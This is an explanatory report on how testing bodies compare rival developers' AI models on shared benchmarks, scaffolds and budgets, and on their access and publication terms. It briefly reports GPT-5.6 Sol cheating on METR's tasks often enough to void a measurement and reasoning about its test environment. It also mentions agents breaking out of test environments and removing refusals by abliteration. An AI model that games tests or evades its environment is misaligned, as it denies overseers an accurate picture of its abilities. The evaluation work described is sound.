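# Independent testing of rival developers' AI models on one protocol

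## What a uniform test is and who runs one

Uniform testing means running the same test in the same way on AI models from several competing developers, so that readers can compare the scores. A handful of nonprofits, government institutes, and university and industry groups do this work, mostly on large language models and on agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Developers also test their own models. When a company releases a large model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The company compares the results with thresholds in its own safety framework, a policy that lists which abilities would lead it to add protections. It then announces a verdict, such as that the model is high risk for cyberattacks or is below the threshold for biological weapons.

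Verdicts of this kind from two companies can't be compared, partly because the companies word their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording company by company. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks concerns what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's concerns consequences, and requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model can meet OpenAI's condition without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026. When OpenAI and Anthropic each released a strong model that April, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards under its framework, while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. These outcomes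 reflect the companies' policies and give almost no indication of which model was better at hacking.

The texts are closer on biological weapons, at least for the lower threshold, where all three companies describe help to people of modest skill or means. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that the frameworks in general often leave open whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. It also says that most of them compare a new model with earlier AI models, a baseline that rises with every release, instead of with people working without AI.

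Companies often rely on private tests that nobody outside can check, so better wording would not be enough. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a common minimum threshold and a shared measurement procedure. For cyberattacks, they propose that a model meets the threshold if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network even once within 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Two testers could both measure this, which they could not do with a phrase like "reasonably hardened targets".

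### The five things held fixed

In a uniform test, one body sets the tasks, scaffold, token budget and scoring rules, applies them to models from several developers, and records which version of each model it ran.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, which are questions or exercises, with a rule for scoring them. If one company tests its model on textbook biology and another on laboratory troubleshooting, their scores measure different things. Even identical tasks can favour one model if the tasks or their answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Testers guard against this with held-out tasks, which they keep from the public and from developers.

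A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It gives the model tools such as a command line, feeds the result of each action back to it in a loop, and keeps a memory of the work so far. A weaker model with a good scaffold may finish a task that a stronger model fails with a poor one. Choosing a scaffold is part of elicitation, which is the tester's work on prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance from a model. The token budget is how much text a model may read and write on one task before the tester stops the run.

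Testers need to be careful about which version of a model they test, because a single product name covers several. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, and the one a tester receives before release may differ from the one customers get. A tester may instead receive a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. The product on sale normally has model-level safeguards, meaning refusal behaviour trained into the model. It often also has system-level safeguards, which are filters and classifiers around the model that the company can switch off without changing the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own hardware, but the download does not include the developer's filters. Comparing one company's helpful-only model with another company's finished product would spoil a test even if everything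 else matched.

Scoring rules cover who or what grades the answers, how many attempts count and what voids a run. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, gives no points for answers in the wrong format on one multiple-choice science test, so a model with poor formatting can score below random guessing. The rules must also cover cheating, where a model raises its score by exploiting the test environment or using disallowed methods instead of solving the task.

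An invented example shows how much one of these choices can affect the results. Two models, Alder and Birch, attempt 100 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Only the token budget changes, while the tasks, scaffold, model versions and scoring stay the same.

| Token budget per task | Alder solves | Birch solves |
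|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 35 |
| 10 million | 45 | 60 |

Alder tries the likely attacks quickly and gains little from a larger token budget. Birch works slowly, and 25 of the tasks it can solve take it more than a million tokens, so a budget of 1 million cuts those runs off. Suppose each developer tests its own model and both treat 50 solved tasks as the threshold for high risk. Alder's developer allows 10 million tokens and reports 45 solved tasks, while Birch's allows 1 million and reports 35. By these reports, both models are below the threshold and Alder looks stronger. With 10 million tokens, Birch would solve 60 tasks, which is 15 more than Alder and well over the threshold.

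A uniform test at 1 million tokens would put Alder ahead, and that result would also be correct for that budget. Fixing the budget gives the comparison a definite meaning. The tester still has to judge which budget best matches a real attacker's resources, and publish that judgement.

### Ability, safeguards and propensity

Tests of this kind measure three things. Some measure capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Others measure whether a model's safeguards hold when someone makes a hazardous request, such as asking for help with a weapon or an attack. A third group measures propensity, meaning how often a model does something when it could, such as how often an agent breaks a rule that keeps it from its goal.

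Ability and safeguards are easy to confuse because a refusal and a failure can look alike in a score. A model that declines every virology question gets zero on a virology test, whatever it knows. For this reason, developers frequently give the US government's testing centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The score from such a version reveals little about what the public could get out of the finished product. A good refusal record may show only that the filters work, not that the model is weak, and users can bypass the filters if the weights are open. A model that answers every dangerous question badly would fail a safeguards test but add little danger.

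A model's measured propensity to misbehave depends partly on its ability. An agent too weak to break out of its test environment will have a break-out rate of zero, and a stronger successor may have a higher rate because it is now able to break out, even if its inclinations haven't changed. A very able model may also almost never misbehave. Testers need to measure both ability and propensity because neither predicts the other.

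None of the three measures risk by itself. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm from a success. An ability test bears mainly on the chance of success, and they treat even a test on a realistic simulated network as a proxy for that chance. By their calculation, the same abilities can pose an unacceptable risk when a model's weights are open and perhaps an acceptable one when access is tightly controlled.

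### The testing bodies

Two of the testers are parts of governments. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, on a budget of £66 million a year. In July 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the institute would move from the science department to the centre of government. In October the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute publishes individual evaluations, open-source testing software called Inspect, and a Frontier AI Trends Report. The report's first edition, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing.

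The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", but the older name is still more familiar. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also publishes assessments of Chinese models and research on testing. Its public budget is small, at $10 million a year according to Mint's column *AI oversight*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI is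 therefore independent of the companies but hardly neutral between countries.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents and the chance that their developers lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR also publishes risk assessments of AI companies, including a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts access and large amounts of free model use from them.

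SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. It publishes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical problems in virus research, and a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies. It runs all the models with identical configurations and measures safeguards separately from ability. Its AI team has closer financial ties to the developers than METR does. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, test licences sold to several leading developers, and contracts with CAISI and the EU's AI Office. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, supported the development of the virology test, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

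MLCommons is an industry consortium funded largely by fees from its members, which include chip makers and AI developers. It became known for speed tests of computer hardware and now also publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how models respond to hazardous prompts. The HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) team is part of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and is funded by the university and research grants. It publishes leaderboards along with the prompts and the models' answers, so other researchers can inspect a score question by question.

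Epoch AI tests models as part of its broader study of trends in AI. Its largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of whose models Epoch tests, and discloses that Epoch keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares. Epoch considers editorial independence when choosing partners. The clearest case of a developer being involved in a test is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics that OpenAI commissioned Epoch to develop and on which Epoch then scores OpenAI's rivals.

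The testers also depend on one another. The AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which has engaged Epoch to build a software-engineering benchmark. SecureBio's summary index of biology ability uses Epoch's method, and Epoch runs its own tests on the institute's Inspect software. Common tools make results easier to compare, but a flaw in one could affect several bodies' results at once, and agreement between them would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

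### What is uniform in Epoch's Benchmarking Hub

Epoch's Benchmarking Hub, a public database of scores, is probably the easiest place to mistake a collection of results for a uniform test. Epoch launched it on 27 November 2024 with two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems from a set of school competition mathematics (Epoch AI, 2024). Epoch ran both benchmarks itself, so the whole Hub was uniform at that point. Epoch rebuilt the Hub in February 2025. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains that from then on Epoch stored the prompt, response and score for every question and shared the code that ran and graded the tests.

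The Hub has since added results from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a page that combines Epoch's own figures with those from developers and third parties. Epoch prefers outside benchmarks that are rigorous, widely used and too expensive for it to run, and takes scores from official leaderboards or primary sources where it can. This widens the coverage, but Epoch knows much less detail about how those runs went. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, states that the outside data generally do not use the same scaffold for different models, even on the same benchmark.

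Epoch's internal runs use documented and consistent settings, with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and several repeat runs for most models. Epoch leaves temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, at each developer's default, so the value can vary from model to model.

Different settings alone can change a model's score. Epoch once measured a Claude model well below its published score on the same benchmark. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not trace the exact cause, because published scores often come without the prompt and temperature used. The Hub's download keeps internal and external runs in separate tables, so readers can use only the uniform part. Epoch uses both kinds of run to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model.

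## Obtaining the models: which versions are tested and which developers are missed

How a tester gets a model largely determines which version it tests. The simplest way is to pay for the public API, the connection through which customers' software sends prompts to a model on the company's servers. Some developers also post their models' weights for anyone to download. The tester needs the developer's help to get anything else, such as a pre-release checkpoint, a version with the filters off, a helpful-only version, or a model that the company uses internally but does not sell. A developer that provides more access usually also gets more say over what the tester publishes.

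### The public product, filters included

A tester using the public API gets the same access as a paying customer. The tester needs nobody's permission and can treat every company alike, and other people can repeat the run. However, filters can block requests, and a blocked request scores zero, just as a failed one does, so the score is only a minimum for the model's ability. Because each company sets its filters differently, the score understates some models' ability more than others'.

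SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, ran into this problem with GDPx, a test of AI agents that it released on 2 November 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes very hard tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, software engineering, law and biology. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir.

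Kan and colleagues think the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra are too low because safety classifiers sometimes intervened on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They therefore published a second ranking without those three fields. Tamindir reports that Astra rises from third place to first in that ranking.

SemiAnalysis's remarks on individual fields are compatible with that report but do not prove it. Among the eight remaining fields, Opus 5.5 leads in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. Astra leads in materials science and recursive self-improvement (AI research that improves AI). Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly wins software engineering, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Opus wins more fields than Astra, so Astra can come first only through the size of its margins. Kan and colleagues say Astra won recursive self-improvement "convincingly".

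Dropping the filtered fields makes the overall ranking fairer, but it also discards the evidence on hacking and biology, the main subjects of most tests of dangerous ability. It does not show how Opus or Astra would have done in those fields without classifiers. The rankings within those fields still partly reflect the filters. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because its classifiers are weaker. They also call Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available cyber model by a clear margin. Such results are useful to a customer choosing a product, who gets no benefit from abilities that a filter blocks, but someone worried about attackers getting round the filters would need a different test.

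GDPx also compares products because the agent software differs between models, although the tasks and the eight-hour limit are the same. Tamindir reports that SemiAnalysis ran each model in its developer's own software where it could, so Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code, Astra in Codex and Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity.

### Weights on the tester's own machines

A tester that downloads a model's weights has a version that no company can update during the test. The tester doesn't have to show its private tasks to the developer, and it can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it from sale. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tests Chinese models this way. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did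 the same with DeepSeek's models, and sent nothing to either company's API or to the other firms that host these models.

If a tester hosts a model and configures it badly, the model performs worse, and readers might blame the model for the tester's mistake. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve the same form to its own users. It used the settings Z.ai recommends, including those for temperature and reasoning length. It then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, the GPQA Diamond science questions and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, and reproduced the company's results.

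This is a sensible check. It suggests that CAISI's copy was sound, and it gives outside support to two numbers that previously only Z.ai had reported. But both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they could miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of steps of agent work.

Downloading the weights also doesn't give a tester everything the developer knows about using them. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a tester who missed the prompt would have reported lower scores for the same model.

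A self-hosted test can't show how the developer's own service behaves, since the service may have filters that the download lacks. CAISI warns that testing through the companies' APIs could give different results, especially on safeguards. But people will also use open-weight models outside the developer's service, and anyone with the weights can apply abliteration, a technique for removing a model's refusal behaviour. CAISI did not test any abliterated versions. It tried to get past the refusals with prompts alone, and it treats the result as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

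### Filters off, refusals on

CAISI relies on developers' cooperation to test closed models. It measured the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on versions the public cannot get, with the system-level safeguards disabled. It left the model-level safeguards in place on every model, American and Chinese. To test safeguards, it used the public configuration of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the classifiers running. The report therefore covers two versions of both models, one suited to measuring abilities and the other to testing safeguards.

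Switching off the filters also makes the comparison between countries fairer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters from Z.ai, so GPT-5.5 would have been at a disadvantage with all its classifiers running. Trained refusals could still distort the results. GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, so refusals seem to have mattered little for it in that area. If the American models sometimes refused during the ability tests, CAISI will have underestimated their lead in hacking.

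If a helpful-only version of a model fails a task, the tester can be fairly sure that it lacked the ability and wasn't just refusing. But hardly anyone can repeat the test. The different training may also have changed the model's abilities somewhat, so its score may not match what the released model could do if its refusals were bypassed.

Testers do not always make clear which of these versions they had. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the ordinary one. METR (2026) does not define the word, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had removed only the filters or also the model's refusals.

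### Checkpoints before release

METR's evaluation of Sol shows what a developer can provide under an agreement. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, the railfree version, and access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also sent setup instructions for its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and it told METR about internal incidents.

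Testers may not always get the final checkpoint. The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes an entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". The label presumably means that METR measured an early checkpoint. If so, the measured time horizon may not apply to the version that customers later used.

Testers can learn things from a model's raw reasoning that its scores don't show. METR saw in Sol's reasoning that the model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A tester with only the public API would have had to guess this from the model's actions.

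METR depended on OpenAI for part of its verdict on Sol. The model cheated so often that METR did not trust its own time-horizon measurement. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it did not come from a uniform test.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions or soften its wording as a result. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust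 formal oversight. It had accepted the same review requirement for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR's assurance about the review covers only the reports it published. If a developer blocked a report, readers would never see it. That risk is smaller for work that a tester can later repeat on the public model, and METR was free to publish the parts that depended only on information now public.

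Short access periods also limit testing. METR had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff first use a small set of practice tasks to learn how the model behaves and choose a scaffold. They then launch about a thousand runs, six for each task, restart those that break, and have several people check suspicious runs for cheating. Ten business days leave almost no room for a second attempt, and a rushed choice of scaffold makes a model look weaker than it is.

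A developer can also withdraw this access altogether. Anthropic halted external cyber tests of its models on 23 July 2026 and resumed them some weeks later. During such a halt, outsiders can test only the public product, where classifiers hide much of a model's cyber ability.

No public rule required the American companies to offer better access. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models, but it had not released the text as of 10 September, CBS News reported. Outsiders therefore could not tell what access the companies were expected to give.

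### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their newest models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. A test of public products misses these models, however well the tester runs it.

METR first got access to internal models from several companies in early 2026, during the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was studying the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

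From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied a single company in much more depth, investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is far from certain of this, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

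According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the study at length, the material available to METR included benchmark scores for internal models with samples of the tasks, records of training and computing power, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. The interviews did not cover some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, METR estimates that models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up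 its own development?* gives the codenames of three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval reaches down to 1.5. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. thezvi argues that with only public models, someone could still claim that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer internal models are evidence against that claim, and a test limited to public models would have missed them.

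METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small AI news site. To explain the gap, METR reportedly suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration would come from a low starting point. METR also says it might be overestimating the speed-up because Anthropic's early growth was slow and because the index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR worked from scores that Anthropic supplied, so the study is an outside review of one developer's data and does not rank Anthropic against other developers.

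Very little of the evidence is public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

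Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would increase the danger by giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument has some force, since data good enough to verify the finding might well help a rival to copy it. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything important about an AI company's research, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic redacted the right details.

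### Who may publish what

In October 2026 Anthropic set out more general terms for outside evaluators. Reuters reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact passages and they may dispute the redactions in public. METR is at the top level, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

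Six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to much the same internal systems as the company's own risk teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, and can only require narrowly defined redactions. On paper, this is a clear improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion outright. McCandlish describes the arrangement as separate from the November study, so the heavy redactions in that study don't show how well the new terms work.

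SecureBio is at the lowest level, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. It presents deep access as a way to bring evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems closer to the company's own. But Anthropic picks the evaluators, which experts cited by NDTV see as a threat to their independence. Six people inside Anthropic can learn a great deal about the company, but they can't compare it with OpenAI or Google unless those companies open the same records on similar terms.

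### Which developers the tests miss

Public tests leave out many developers. The table shows which models from ten developers appear in four exercises. The time-horizon column gives each developer's newest model in METR's log as of August 2026 and the month METR added it. The CAISI column covers the main ability results of the GLM-5.2 assessment. A dash means the source names no model from that developer.

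| Developer | METR time horizons | METR pilot on internal models, early 2026 | CAISI, July 2026 | GDPx, November 2026, from Tamindir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | took part | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, early (May 2026) | took part | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) | took part | – | Gemini 4 Carbon |
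| Meta | – | took part | – | Muse Wonder Full |
| xAI | Grok-4 (July 2025) | – | – | Grok 4.7 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (June 2025) | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | GLM-5.2 | GLM 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen models (June 2025) | – | – | – |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column with models from 2026. The French company Mistral appears in none. However, a dash in the last column doesn't prove that SemiAnalysis left a developer out, because GDPx covered 20 models and Tamindir names only eight. SecureBio's dashboard covers nine companies, more than most of these tests.

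METR says it skips some releases because its capacity is limited. It tends to prioritize evaluations that someone will use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and it runs others to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Its August page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, so even the best-covered companies have models missing from the series.

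Open-weight models are free to download but still inconvenient for METR to test, because it looks for an outside provider to run them. The provider must serve the model correctly and reliably. For METR's private tasks, it must also support zero data retention, meaning that it stores nothing METR sends, since a stored copy could leak or end up in a future model's training data. CAISI avoids this problem by hosting the weights itself, which required several kinds of high-end graphics processors.

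Lack of access doesn't explain every absence. xAI has given METR access and free model use, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but the newest xAI model in the log is Grok-4, from July 2025. Meta took part in the pilot on internal models, but no Meta model has a time horizon. CAISI tested only a few of the strongest American models, probably because its assessment was meant to compare a Chinese model with the American frontier.

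The strongest models are probably the most likely to be missing from METR's series. METR publishes a figure once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. This keeps doubtful numbers off the chart, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a very strong model may get no figure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, was not in the log in August. The top of the chart therefore understated what AI could do that summer.

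The table also shows that the newest models one body has tested are rarely the newest another has tested. Only Mythos Preview appears in both METR's column and CAISI's, and METR's entry is labelled "early". The two bodies do overlap on older models. CAISI also compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and METR has measured time horizons for the last two. No model in the GDPx column appears in METR's or CAISI's. To check whether these tests agree about a company's newest models, a reader would mostly have to compare a version tested by METR with a later one tested by CAISI or SemiAnalysis, and could not tell whether a difference in results came from the tests or from a change in the model.

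## Giving every model the same agent and budget

A language model only takes in and returns text, so a tester also has to choose a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold sends the model a description of the bug, a list of tools and the size of its token budget. The model replies with a request, such as a command to search the code for a function name. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget.

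Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a scaffold of this kind for a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from public Python projects. After every turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain. It provides a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's.

Testers also have to decide how to handle malformed replies. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent*, the software for one set of puzzle games retries when a model's structured reply is invalid. If it counted that reply as a wasted move instead, a model that chose good moves but formatted them badly would score lower.

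Testers call the plain loop ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares it with more elaborate designs. In METR's Triframe, one subagent gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further subagents rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the top-rated action. Anthropic's Claude Code can launch subagents to search code or plan. OpenAI's Codex is closer to ReAct but has a better file editor. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each developer has optimised its product for its own models.

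### Identical conditions or best performance

One idea of fairness is to give every model the same scaffold. A difference in scores then can't come from one company's engineers writing better agent software, and other people can repeat the test easily. It also stops testers from adjusting the software until a favoured model does well. In a trial by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks, a scaffold built around particular public games took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another, according to the technology site Noqta.

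But a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. The 33% was correct for Epoch's setup but a poor guide to how many bugs the model could fix. Some models in Epoch's runs often failed to call the tools at all. Brand and Denain explain that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others.

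The alternative is to test each model at its best. This suits questions about danger, since an attacker will use whatever software works, not just a tester's plain loop. But the score then depends on how much work went into the scaffold, which might put developers with fewer engineers at a disadvantage. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14–16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when xAI's own scaffold replaced a public one.

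It also leaves room for argument about how well a rival's model can do. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows two sets of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 in a different harness and got 88.0%, which would erase the gap.

### What testers do in practice

CAISI comes close to giving every model the same agent and budget. It ran its agent tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with the ReAct agent built into the Inspect software, using the same agent and budgets as in its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The exception was ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test, for which CAISI adjusted the agent to resemble the benchmark's public version and limited runs to 300 messages. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators',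 probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. These scores are therefore better compared with each other than with a developer's figure.

METR gives every model the same selection procedure, though different models may end up with different scaffolds. Staff use practice tasks to choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and others, and to fix faults unrelated to ability. The practice tasks need to be separate from the graded ones, because choosing the scaffold with the best graded results would partly select for luck. METR's preliminary figures suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using a single scaffold would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

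For GDPx, SemiAnalysis instead ran models in their makers' own agents where it could. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* describes a similar leaderboard, with entries in Claude Code, Codex, Kimi Code and Muse Code.

A developer's own agent may not be the best one for a test, though. When METR recomputed its time horizons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. METR points out that people usually supervise these products, whereas its test agents work alone. It also acknowledges that its versions of the two products were rough, and that OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might have suited Codex better.

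### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now publishes results under both approaches. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules a player must work out without instructions, and the score depends partly on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

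The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

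| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

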